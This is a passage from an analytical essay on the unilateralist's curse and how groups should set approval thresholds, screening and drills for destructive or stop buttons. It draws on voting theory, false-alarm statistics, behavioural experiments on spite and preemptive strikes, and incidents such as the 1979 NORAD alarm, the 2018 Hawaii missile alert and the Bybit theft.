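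A vote does nearly as well as sharing everything and is much easier to organise. Deciding who should vote is harder. If three people can take an action that affects millions, it seems odd to let only those three vote. That would also exclude people who could have built the button but thought it a bad idea, which tilts the vote towards those who like it. If one of five countries intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four have a good reason not to let it vote.

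### Would sensible holders fall for it?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the model's holders are naive because they act on their own impressions without considering what the others' inaction implies. It applies a 1998 result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer about jury voting.

Suppose 15 researchers can each publish the same paper, which may be useful or dangerous, and each judges which it is correctly 75% of the time. If they all act on their own judgment, a dangerous paper gets out 99% of the time. A more careful researcher would reason that her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, that their silence would mean they all had doubts, and that she should therefore stay silent too. But if all 15 reason this way, they will stay silent whatever they think of the paper. She then learns nothing from the others' silence, so she might as well publish if she thinks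 the paper is useful.

The researchers can escape this loop if each publishes a useful-looking paper only some of the time, here about 15%. A dangerous paper then gets out 43% of the time, and a useful one goes unpublished 18% of the time. Both figures would be almost the same for a million researchers, so a larger group no longer makes disaster nearly certain. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes the same solution in a footnote.

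The risk therefore doesn't always have to climb towards 100%, contrary to a common claim. A majority vote is still better than independent action, because the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time if they voted. Limiting the risk without a vote also requires everyone to know roughly how many holders there are, calculate the same probability and trust the others to follow it. Experiments can test whether people behave anything like this.

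### When one person can block

The curse also works in reverse when a group can act only if everyone agrees. With five holders, the most pessimistic one decides, and a good action worth +1 fails 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god whom the ruler of the underworld agreed to release if everything wept for him. One giantess refused, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a similar power, although a veto there often reflects a country's own interests rather than a different view of the common good.

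A person with a veto should therefore hesitate to use it, for the same reason that a person with a launch button should hesitate to press it. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a LessWrong discussion, considers people who try to stop others from publishing. One contributor thinks votes on the forum reduce the problem, because most decisions there are small and people learn from the reactions to each other's posts. Votes work less well when only experts can see a danger. The experts then have to explain it, which can look like an attempt to shut down the discussion.

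Sometimes a group wants to give each member a veto. *The Superiority of Majority Rules with Veto Power* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) shows that such a group can do better than ordinary unanimity by letting members vote "no" without vetoing. A proposal then passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. Under unanimity, a member with mild doubts must either vote "yes" despite them or block the proposal. With a separate veto, she can vote "no" and leave the decision to the majority.

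An emergency stop that any worker can use in effect gives each of them a veto over continuing. The most worried worker therefore decides whether work stops, which is acceptable only because each halt does little harm.

### Does the curse matter in practice?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that societies often deal with the problem already. A city could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but he finds it very unlikely that one would do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries usually negotiate over problems of this kind, which makes them share information. Other institutions rely on people acting even when they are probably wrong. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because many later stages exist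 to find them. Similarly, society benefits when entrepreneurs try their ideas, even though most overrate them.

He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, because institutions have had little chance to adapt to them. Lead in petrol is one of his examples. Governments in the 1920s had no effective way to catch a pollutant, so the inventor of leaded petrol should have been much more careful.

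The drug example is persuasive because other people can still say no. Similarly, an officer who passes on a doubtful warning does less harm if three more command centres will check it. But pressing the button that fires the missiles is the last step, so nobody can correct a mistake after it. Armstrong's reassurance therefore applies well to proposals and reports but poorly to a destruction option.

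### What about the lone dissenters who were right?

Many people we now admire acted against the views of those around them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists Petrov, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from a lost promotion to prison, and that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress. It also says that critics of a dangerous action should explain the specific danger.

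Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support their rule. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the other people with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote, he would have kept quiet. In the 2013 version, they add Galileo, who by the same rule should perhaps have obeyed the Church, and call this implication embarrassing.

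"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to the objection that many people who defied their group turned out to be right. Successful rebels may simply be easier to remember than failed ones. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by offsetting that deference. Acting alone may also have turned out well by luck. A bad bet is unlikely to win hundreds of times in a row, but if all those rebels were in effect betting that science and innovation would turn out well, they won only one bet. For Ellsberg, the paper suggests counting the votes of the public as well as those of people with security clearances. That makes a leak easy to justify, though, because a would-be leaker can nearly always imagine an audience that agrees with him.

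One commenter gives a better answer to the objection, which is that the curse applies to people who share a goal but disagree on the facts. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were involved in what the papers exposed, and Tubman and the slaveholders had no common goal. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether one of nine colleagues should act against the other eight.

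The examples also differ in what happens if the dissenter is wrong. Other doctors could test handwashing and drop it if it didn't work. Petrov declined to pass on a warning, so his example supports letting one person hold back destruction but hardly supports letting one person begin it. Another commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". That seems right for a destruction option, since a group learns more when members disagree openly and loses little by making them persuade somebody else before they act.

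### Requiring several people to agree

An approval threshold puts this advice into the mechanism. If *n* people hold the button and at least *k* must press it before anything happens, the chance that the group presses is

*P = the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *j* of them press. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used this formula to study how firms choose projects, which they can wrongly accept or wrongly reject.

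Suppose nine people hold the button. Each has a 5% chance of pressing it in a false alarm and an 80% chance of pressing it in a real emergency. Nine people can form 36 pairs, so the chance that exactly two press in a false alarm is 36 × 0.05² × 0.95⁷, or 6.3%. The last column of the table adds a 2% chance that a forged message convinces all nine at once.

| Approvals needed | False presses | Missed presses | False presses with possible forgery |
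|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.00005% | 38% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 0.002% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| 7 | Under 0.0001% | 26% | 2.0% |
| 8 | Under 0.0001% | 56% | 2.0% |
| 9 | Under 0.0001% | 87% | 2.0% |

If approvals can't be forged, requiring three instead of one cuts false presses from 37% to 0.8%, and the group still misses only 3 real emergencies in 10,000. Beyond five, each extra approval prevents almost no false presses but makes the group miss many more emergencies. If all nine people must agree, they miss 87% of real emergencies, even though each person would recognize one 80% of the time.

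Having more holders than the threshold requires also helps. If only three people hold the button and all three must agree, they press in 0.0125% of false alarms and miss 49% of real emergencies. Requiring five of nine holders to agree reduces both kinds of error. A two-person rule with exactly two holders misses 36% of emergencies, which is a good reason to have spare holders who can form a pair. The extra holders cost money and take time, and each needs training and protection.

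The holders can also decide one after another, with each passing the matter on only if they approve. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. Everyone must still approve, as in a unanimous vote, but the process usually takes less work. If there are nine holders, a false alarm reaches only 1.05 of them on average, because the first person nearly always stops it. A real emergency takes longer, because each person has to wait for the one before. If the decision might have to be made in 15 minutes, asking everyone at once is safer.

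### One message that fools everyone

The last column of the table hardly changes once four approvals are required. A forged message that convinces all nine holders will get past any threshold, so the rate of false presses never falls below 2%. With five approvals required, independent mistakes cause a false press in about one in 30,000 false alarms, while the forgery causes one in 50. A group that counted only independent mistakes would therefore underestimate its risk by a factor of about 600.

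Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, having three pumps is little better than having one if the same flood stops them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Actions to Reduce Common Cause Failures* describes preventing such failures as very important to the safety of nuclear plants, which rely heavily on backup equipment.

In February 2025, thieves took $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several employees to sign large transfers. This transfer needed three signatures, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. Bybit collected them through an outside service called Safe{Wallet}. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the attackers tricked one of that service's developers, took over his computer, and used his access to change what customers saw on their screens. All of Bybit's signers relied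 on the same compromised web page, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025).

A fourth signer looking at that page would probably have signed too, but one who checked the transfer on a separate system might have noticed that something was wrong. In the nine-holder example with four approvals, cutting the chance of a convincing forgery from 2% to 0.2% reduces false presses to about 0.3%, and no increase in the threshold can bring them that low.

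A shared fault can also cause missed presses. If the holders all depend on one phone network and it fails in 2% of emergencies, the group will miss at least 2% of them, even if any holder can press the button alone.

### When extra people make each other careless

Adding a holder or a required approval may also change how everyone else behaves, which this section has so far ignored. After the attacks of September 2001, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that hiring more guards for American nuclear sites could make them less secure, because one bad guard can defeat the others from inside, guards may leave the work to their colleagues, and an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system on a computer, and the results supported two of these three reasons.

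Button holders could easily leave the checking to each other. Suppose a group of nine raises its threshold from two to three, and each holder relaxes because two others must also agree. If each holder's chance of approving a press in a false alarm rises from 5% to 15%, the group will press in 14% of false alarms, up from 7.1% when it needed only two approvals but each holder was more careful.

Those numbers are invented, and so were Sagan's, as Bunn (2004) pointed out in reply in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards and useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five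 guards and declines slowly after that. If the loss is only 5%, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for well over a dozen guards. No public data showed which assumption was right, so Bunn suggested finding out from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

He also saw an advantage of larger forces that Sagan had missed. A larger force is more likely to include a traitor, but it may also have enough people to apply a two-person rule wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. A very small force might have to leave somebody alone with the keys. So extra people are most useful if the group changes its rules when they arrive and gives each of them something specific to check.

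### Choosing the threshold

To choose *k*, a group can calculate how strong the evidence is when exactly *k* holders approve and the rest refuse. In the nine-holder example, an approval is 16 times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm (80% against 5%), and a refusal is about 0.21 times as likely (20% against 95%). If four approve and five refuse, the combined evidence is 16⁴ × 0.21⁵, or about 27 to 1 in favour of a real emergency. If three approve and six refuse, the refusals outweigh the approvals, and the combined evidence is about 0.36 to 1, or nearly 3 to 1 against.

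The group then compares this number with what Sah and Stiglitz call β. For a button,

*β = (false alarms per real emergency) × (harm of a false press ÷ harm of a missed press).*

The best threshold is the smallest *k* at which the evidence is at least as large as β. With nine holders of this quality, the ranges are very wide:

| β | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.00006 to 0.005 | 2 of 9 |
| 0.005 to 0.36 | 3 of 9 |
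| 0.36 to 27 | 4 of 9 |
| 27 to 2,060 | 5 of 9 |
| 2,060 to 157,000 | 6 of 9 |

Each row covers a factor of 76 because changing one refusal to an approval makes the evidence 76 times stronger. A group can therefore misjudge the harms by a factor of ten and still pick a threshold within one approval of the best one. Knowing how reliable the holders are matters more than knowing the harms precisely.

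Sah and Stiglitz also prove some general rules. A simple majority is best when the two kinds of individual error are equally likely and β is 1. A higher β calls for a higher threshold. A group that adds members should raise the threshold, but by less than the number added. Sah and Stiglitz note that a group could eliminate its errors if consulting more people took no resources. This is true only of independent errors, so adding holders doesn't protect against a forged message that all of them would believe.

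The calculation also assumes that everyone has looked. If four of the nine are asleep, their silence is not evidence that the alarm is false, and the group should base its decision on the five who answered.

### Different thresholds for stopping, restarting and destroying

Suppose nine managers control a pipeline, there are nine false alarms for each real leak, and missing a leak does 99 times as much harm as a needless halt. Then β is 9 ÷ 99, or about 0.09, and three managers should be enough to stop the flow.

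A factory machine should still have an open stop, which any worker can use without collecting three signatures. The nine managers all see the same readings and can answer at once, but perhaps only one worker can see that a machine has caught someone's sleeve, which leaves only one informed holder.

Restarting the pipeline should be harder than stopping it. If three worried managers are enough to justify a halt, the pipeline should stay shut while three are still worried, so at least seven of the nine must approve a restart. Otherwise six managers could restart the flow and the other three could immediately stop it again.

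The economist Martin Weitzman proposes a similar pair of rules for cooling the planet in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). He worries that sulphates are so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling could impose it on everyone. He would therefore require three-quarters of the votes to increase cooling, but only one-quarter to reduce it.

The fractions come from his assumption that each unit of too much cooling does three times as much harm as a unit of too little. Suppose a share *s* of voters wants slightly more cooling. An increase helps each of them by one unit and hurts each of the others by three, so it does good overall only if *s* is greater than 3 × (1 − *s*), or more than three-quarters. A reduction helps each person who wants less cooling by three units and hurts each of the others by one, so it does good overall if more than a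 quarter of voters want it.

Weitzman's voters want different things, while the pipeline managers share a goal but disagree about whether there is a leak. His result also depends on everyone suffering in the same three-to-one ratio, which he chose somewhat arbitrarily, and he admits the proposal is almost surely naive. Still, in both cases the group should make it easy to move in the safer direction and hard to move back.

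With a destruction option, a false press does more harm than a missed one. Suppose it does five times as much, and there are again nine false alarms for each real need. Then β is 45, and the best threshold is five of nine. If a real need arises only once in 1,000 alarms, β is nearly 5,000 and the threshold rises to six. Destroying something takes fewer approvals than restarting a pipeline because these holders rarely see danger where there is none but overlook real danger 20% of the time, so their alarm is stronger evidence than their reassurance.

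Forgery is a much bigger problem for a destruction option than the exact threshold. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, a missed press does one unit of harm, and a false press does five. With five of nine needed and no forgery, the button prevents an average of about 0.098 units of harm per alarm, and false presses cause almost none. A 2% chance of a convincing forgery in each false alarm adds 0.9 × 0.02 × 5, or 0.09 units of harm, which cancels more than nine-tenths of the benefit. If a false press were six times as harmful as a missed one, the button would do more harm than good at any threshold. The group would then have to find a way to detect the forgery or get rid of the button.

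## Why buttons are pressed wrongly, and how to choose holders

People can press the button wrongly as a joke, because they believe a forged message, through honest misjudgement, or out of fear of an enemy. Someone who presses for fun needs a reason to take the button seriously, but someone who believes a forged order already does, and needs a way to find out that the order is false. Experimenters have studied misjudgement, spite and fear using small sums of money, while some of the best evidence about false information comes from two real-life alarms.

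### People barely allow for the other holders

Holders can limit the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting as their number grows. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do this. Its eight main experiments, with 1,518 participants, put scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play games for money. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would further it. In a real case, one team made the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from scratch and published the work, although other teams might have held back for fear of helping bioterrorists.

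People often acted when acting looked only slightly better than doing nothing, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes held back when acting looked like a good idea. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. The second reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

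In the fifth experiment, players faced two boxes, one of which held a prize. The group opened Box A unless at least one player chose to impose Box B on everybody. Each player received a private hint, between 51% and 100% reliable, and set the minimum reliability at which they would act on a hint towards Box B.

*Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer model, approximates the bars that these players chose. In groups of three, playing for one cent, the average bar was about 76%, almost exactly the best choice. In groups of 50 it was about 77%, though the best choice was about 97%. Raising the prize to a dollar raised the average bar by roughly four points. So people became a little more careful when more money was at stake, but took almost no account of how many others could act.

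If all 50 players used a bar of 77%, at least one of them would impose Box B in 94% of the rounds in which the prize was in Box A. The group would find the prize 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With a bar of 97%, it would find the prize 96% of the time. These figures are rough, because real players differ and Baldava drew a smooth curve through the data, but the gap is large. Few people could work out the right bar in their heads, but a group can calculate it for its holders and tell them the result, along with how many holders there are.

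### Spite, envy and boredom

Some people will pay to hurt others even when it gains them nothing. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, studied 116 people, mostly students, who played in groups of four at separate computers. They first won money by betting. Two players in each group got larger stakes and a gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. This left the lucky pair with about £11 each and the others with about £6. Every player could then anonymously pay between 2p and 25p for each pound of the others' money they wanted to destroy.

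In the main sessions, 62.5% of players did so, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings. Excluding everyone who seemed to have misunderstood the rules barely changed the result. The price made little difference until it reached 25p.

Much of this destruction was probably envy or a protest against unfairness. Players mostly targeted the richest, and unlucky players cared whether the others deserved their money. Lucky players seem to have destroyed money partly because they expected to lose their own. In a later version, only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* reports that almost half of the players still chose to destroy money.

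In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh designed a game that removed unfairness. Pairs of players repeatedly decided how much of each other's money to destroy. Their starting amounts were equal on average, and destruction was free. When players could see what their partners had done, they destroyed money in only 8.5% of decisions, according to a review by Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*. The rate rose to nearly 40% in another version, where the computer also destroyed money at random, so victims couldn't tell whether their partner was to blame.

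Hiding the culprit in that experiment removed the embarrassment and also prevented revenge in the next round. Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann separated the two effects in *The moral costs of nastiness* (2011) by using a single-round game, so nobody could take revenge whether or not the culprit was hidden. Destroying money cost a fifth of the damage. In the open version, 10% of players destroyed money, compared with 25.8% when the loss could be blamed on chance.

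Even then, malice was not the only motive, since 56% of the people who destroyed money in the hidden version expected their partner to do the same to them. In the experiments that Jeon and Mago review where only one player could destroy money, destruction rates ranged from zero to about 15%. None of these percentages estimates the chance that someone would press a real destruction button, because a person who destroys a stranger's winnings may not be willing to destroy a house or a city.

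The effect of concealment may carry over from experiments to real buttons better than the rates of destruction do. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants, who destroyed money in about 30% of the cases where they could. Destruction was about 15% less common when other participants could see who was responsible, but this estimate varied so much between experiments that it may be partly chance. There was no clear difference when only the victim could see who was responsible.

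Groups can also hide who is responsible for a harmful choice. *Nastiness in Groups*, by Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, found that people were more willing to harm others when they decided as part of a group. Jeon and Mago report that, across more than 10,000 participants, the rate of harmful choices rose from about 4% to 13% when nobody could trace an individual's part in the decision. The rate fell again when others could see the choice or the group had to discuss it. Anonymous approvals could therefore worsen the carelessness that Sagan feared in larger groups of guards.

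Boredom is easier to deal with. In one of the reviewed experiments, giving players something else to do made them destroy less, and describing the money as the group's common property cut destruction almost to zero. A holder on a quiet night shift may have nothing to do except look at the button, and giving them other work would take little effort.

### Fear of being struck first

Fear can make people press a button they would otherwise leave alone. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave pairs of players in Japan 1,500 yen each and a button. If neither pressed it within a minute, both kept their money. Pressing first cost that player 100 yen and the other player 1,000, and it stopped the other player from striking back. Almost half of the players pressed. When only one player in each pair had a working button, one out of 26 used it.

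The players with the only working button had nothing to fear, so spite alone explains very few presses in this game. In another version, players could pay for a defence instead, and most of those who would have attacked chose to defend themselves.

The same researchers repeated the game with 176 students in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), this time reducing the damage to 500 yen, and 19.3% pressed the button. Every player could attack, so the study did not repeat the comparison with a one-sided button. The researchers grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but players attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other. Men attacked more often than women (30% against 5%).

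In *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females*, a separate team (Kawada, Nagasawa and colleagues, 2019) used a red button on the screen. They gave 122 players a nasal spray of either salt water or vasopressin, a hormone linked to defending territory in animals. The attack rate was 14.1% with salt water and 31.0% with vasopressin. Most attackers clicked within a few seconds of getting the chance.

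The attack rates make more sense alongside the costs. Suppose a player is sure of being quick enough to strike first. Striking then costs a fixed amount, while waiting costs the damage multiplied by the chance that the other player attacks. Striking saves money only if

*chance of being attacked > cost of striking ÷ damage from being struck.*

| Experiment | Cost of striking (yen) | Damage (yen) | Striking pays if the chance of attack is above | Players who struck |
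|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | Almost half |
| 2017 | 100 | 500 | 20% | 19.3% |
| 2019, salt water | 700 | 2,500 | 28% | 14.1% |

In the first experiment, nearly half of the players attacked, so players had good reason to fear an attack and strike first, even though nobody wanted a fight. In the 2019 experiment, the chance of being attacked was only half of what would have made striking worthwhile, so players who struck lost more on average than they saved. The experiments differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that people attack less when an attack costs more or does less damage.

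Letting the victim strike back might also help, because the attacker would gain less from going first. This is one reason nuclear states put missiles on submarines, which an enemy can't easily destroy in a first strike. Because a submarine crew can wait and still retaliate, it has less need to act on a doubtful warning.

Trust can also build up. Abbink and Thomas de Haan ran a longer game in which players earned money over several rounds and could pay to knock their partner out. According to Jeon and Mago's summary, nobody attacked when only one player could, but the attack rate was 77.8% when both could. Most attacks came in the first round, and pairs who got through it attacked much less afterwards. Americans also struck Chinese players less often after reading favourable accounts of economic ties between the two countries, according to *War or Peace?*.

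Putting people in pairs did not make them more aggressive. Kawada and colleagues had pairs of players discuss what to do against another pair, and 12.5% of the pairs given salt water attacked, about the same rate as individuals. When one partner had attacked alone and the other had never touched the mouse, the results best fitted a rule that the peaceful partner got their way. This is encouraging for rules that require two people to agree, at least if they can talk to each other.

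### Two alarms that looked real

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon, at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces, and at a backup command post in Maryland. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighter planes took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers then checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no missiles. Test data that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system.

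Four command posts showed the same attack, but they all displayed the output of the same computers, so together they provided only one piece of evidence, even though their agreement must have looked like strong confirmation. The satellites and radars could show whether the attack was real because they did not depend on the test data. The United States later built a separate centre for testing the warning software, so that simulated attacks would no longer run on the computers used to detect real ones.

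In Hawaii, the false information came from a drill. On 13 January 2018, phones across the state showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The warning ended with the words "This is not a drill," and the correction came 38 minutes later. State officials first said that an employee had pressed the wrong button, which suggests a slip of the hand that a clearer menu might have prevented.

Investigators from the Federal Communications Commission instead found that a night-shift supervisor had decided to run a surprise drill as the day shift took over. He phoned the warning officers, pretended to be from the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise" repeated three times, but in between it contained the phrase "this is not a drill". The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, so he was not supervising. One officer said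 he heard "this is not a drill" but missed "exercise". He believed the attack was real and sent the alert, while his colleagues understood it was a drill.

The software showed the officer a prompt to confirm his choice. Such a prompt can catch a click on the wrong line, but he was certain of his choice. The agency also had no correction ready, so its staff lost time working out what to say and whether they had permission to send it.

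### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. As an invented example, suppose that an attack comes on average once in 100 years, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on only one peaceful day in 1,000.

Over 10,000 years, or 3.65 million days, there will be 100 attacks, and the sensor will detect 99 of them. It will also give about 3,650 false alarms. When it goes off, the chance of a real attack is therefore 99 ÷ (99 + 3,650), or 2.6%. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the sensor detects one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a peaceful day, then

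*chance that an alarm is real = a × d ÷ [a × d + (1 − a) × f].*

A second sensor of the same quality changes the answer completely, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| What the officer sees | Real attacks in 10,000 years | False alarms in 10,000 years | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor gives an alarm | 99 | 3,650 | 2.6% |
| Two independent sensors both give an alarm | 98 | 4 | 96% |
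| The first gives an alarm and the second, independent one does not | 1 | 3,646 | 0.03% |
| Both give an alarm, but 5% of the first sensor's false alarms also fool the second | 98 | 186 | 35% |

If the officer waits for both sensors, he misses about two attacks in 100 instead of one, a small loss compared with the more than 3,600 false alarms he avoids. But this benefit is easily lost. If the same fault sets off both sensors just one time in 20, an alarm from both is more likely to be false than real, as the last row shows. In 1979, the same fault affected all four command posts.

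A second sensor that shows no attack is reassuring only if it has had time to detect one, and Petrov's radars had not in the first few minutes. An officer therefore needs to know how long each sensor takes to detect an attack, as well as how reliable it is.

The calculation also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a political crisis makes an attack 100 times as likely that day, the same single-sensor alarm has a 73% chance of being real. But if the officer overestimates how much the crisis has raised the danger because the news has frightened him, he will take a false alarm far too seriously. A group can reduce this problem by agreeing in calmer times how much a crisis should change its estimate, although it may agree on the wrong number.

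### What screening can and can't do

Screening works best against rare, dangerous people. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would misuse the button, and a test rejects 90% of such people and 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 candidates, it rejects 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 500 harmless ones. Most of these rejections are mistaken because dangerous candidates are rare, just as most alarms are false because real emergencies are rare. But rejecting a harmless candidate does little damage if there are plenty of others. If the group chooses 200 holders at random from those who pass, the test reduces the chance that at least one is dangerous from 18% to 2%.

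The US armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program screens people who work with nuclear weapons for problems with their health, behaviour, finances, and alcohol or drug use. Supervisors keep watching them after they start. In the late 1970s the program covered more than 100,000 people and removed roughly 4% to 5% of them each year. That rate shows why a single check at the start is not enough, since people who were fit for the job can become ill, fall into debt or start drinking.

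Screening can also lead people to hide their problems. In 2014 the Air Force suspended about 90 launch officers at Malmstrom, nearly half of those at the base, over cheating on proficiency tests. All of them had passed the reliability checks. Air Force investigators partly blamed commanders who expected perfect scores and treated them as a condition of promotion. A holder who would lose his career for admitting exhaustion has a strong reason to hide it, so a group should let holders step down temporarily without penalty.

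It isn't clear that any personality test could have identified the people who destroyed money in the laboratory. Jeon and Mago call the evidence decidedly mixed. In one study, people who were more open to new experiences destroyed more, but openness is a poor reason to reject a candidate. Another study linked destruction to the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, which would make more sense to screen for. But in a field experiment in Namibia, 16% of those who destroyed a partner's money had also been unusually generous to their group in a separate game.

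The situation often mattered more than who held the button. The players who left a one-sided button alone in 2013 came from the same pool as those who attacked when both sides had one. Screening candidates for spite would have prevented few of those attacks and none of the honest mistakes in the two-box game. On the forum, careful selection of holders did not stop the forged message of 2020.

The test used to choose holders also affects which errors they will make. In the 1970s Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. To the Air Force, an officer who might hesitate could cause a missed press. But a service that removes everyone who asks such questions keeps the people least likely to question a wrong order.

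### Consent, and who should know who pressed

A group should ask people before making them holders, and make it easy to refuse. Candidates need to know what the button does, roughly how many others hold it, how sure they should be before pressing it, and what will happen to them after a mistake. This is fair to them, and the first experiments in this section suggest it is also practical. People were more careful when few could act and they knew the stakes were high, so a holder who thinks the button is harmless is more dangerous than one who has read and accepted the terms.

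Asking for consent changes who ends up with the button, because some careful people will refuse and some of those who accept may like the power. The group should therefore require consent but not treat it as evidence that a volunteer is suitable.

For a destruction option, the group should be able to find out who pressed. The games with hidden culprits suggest this, though complete exposure may not be necessary. Researchers in rural Namibia ran the destruction game with 480 people under three levels of anonymity. When players had to tell the experimenter in person what they had chosen, 15.8% destroyed money. When the experimenter could identify them but the other players could not, 29.8% did. When even the experimenter could not identify them, 19.4% did, though this rate should have been the highest if anonymity alone mattered. Having to explain a decision face to face may restrain people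 more than knowing that a record exists.

A stop option is different, because naming the people who use it can do harm. Factory workers already avoid pulling the cord when they expect a reprimand, and a public list of false alarms would make this worse. The worker's team leader has to know who pulled the cord to help, but managers don't need to hold an honest mistake against the worker.

Whatever the button does, the group should usually keep the list of holders private until somebody presses, because impostors and blackmailers have to find a holder before they can deceive or threaten one. In 2020, the forger knew whom to write to because a holder had asked in public whether to press.

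### Training against impostors

Warning people to be suspicious does not seem to help much. When UC San Diego Health sent fake phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees over eight months, those who had received training were only about 2% less likely to fall for them. Button holders have fewer messages to worry about and more reason to care, so training might work better for them, but a group would be unwise to rely on it.

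A fixed procedure relies less on the holder's judgement. The group tells holders in advance how a genuine order will arrive, and they ignore any order that comes another way. Before acting, a holder confirms the order by calling a number he already has, never one supplied in the message. Nobody can waive this rule, including the head of the organisation, because an impostor is quite likely to pose as the head. The same check has to apply to a message that cancels an order, or a forger could just as easily cause a missed press.

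Forgers often set a deadline that leaves no time to check. A holder facing such a deadline should refuse to use a destruction option but should normally press a stop button. This lets an impostor stop a factory for a few minutes, but that is much better than teaching workers to ignore a warning until they have confirmed it.

### Drills that nobody can mistake

Holders need drills partly because their record in the job is poor evidence of how they would respond to a real attack. In the example with one sensor, an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 97% of the time. He could work for decades, seem calm, and then dismiss a real attack. The group can find out whether he would recognise a real attack only if it simulates one.

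Hawaii's drill went wrong because it used words the officer could have heard in a real emergency, and because the officer's console could send a real alert. Either flaw should have ruled out the drill. A drill should never include the phrase "this is not a drill", even to make it more realistic. It should also run on equipment that can't reach the live system, so that an officer who misunderstands can't do any harm. Everyone on duty, especially supervisors, should know when a drill starts and ends, and a correction should be ready to send in case a false alert still goes out.

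People can also mistake a real event for a drill or a game, as the man in Seattle did. If holders practise on the real console with the button switched off, they may get used to pressing it, and somebody may one day forget to switch it off. Practising in a separate room with its own equipment avoids this.

Simulator drills can test a holder's judgement, but they can't fully test nerve, because people behave differently when they know that nothing is at stake. An officer can know that he is in a simulator without knowing whether the attack on the screen is meant to be real or a false alarm. Instructors can mix convincing false alarms with simulated attacks, delay the second sensor's report, and occasionally send a forged order. They can then count how often officers press the button when they shouldn't and how often they fail to press it when they should, which years of quiet shifts would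 not reveal.

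## Dividing, delaying and pricing a press

Some holders will press the button wrongly, however carefully a group chooses and trains them. Designers can lower this risk by requiring several people for a press, delaying its effect, or making the presser give something up. For more than sixty years, nuclear forces have divided the press among several people, with one major exception at the top of the chain of command.

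### Always and never

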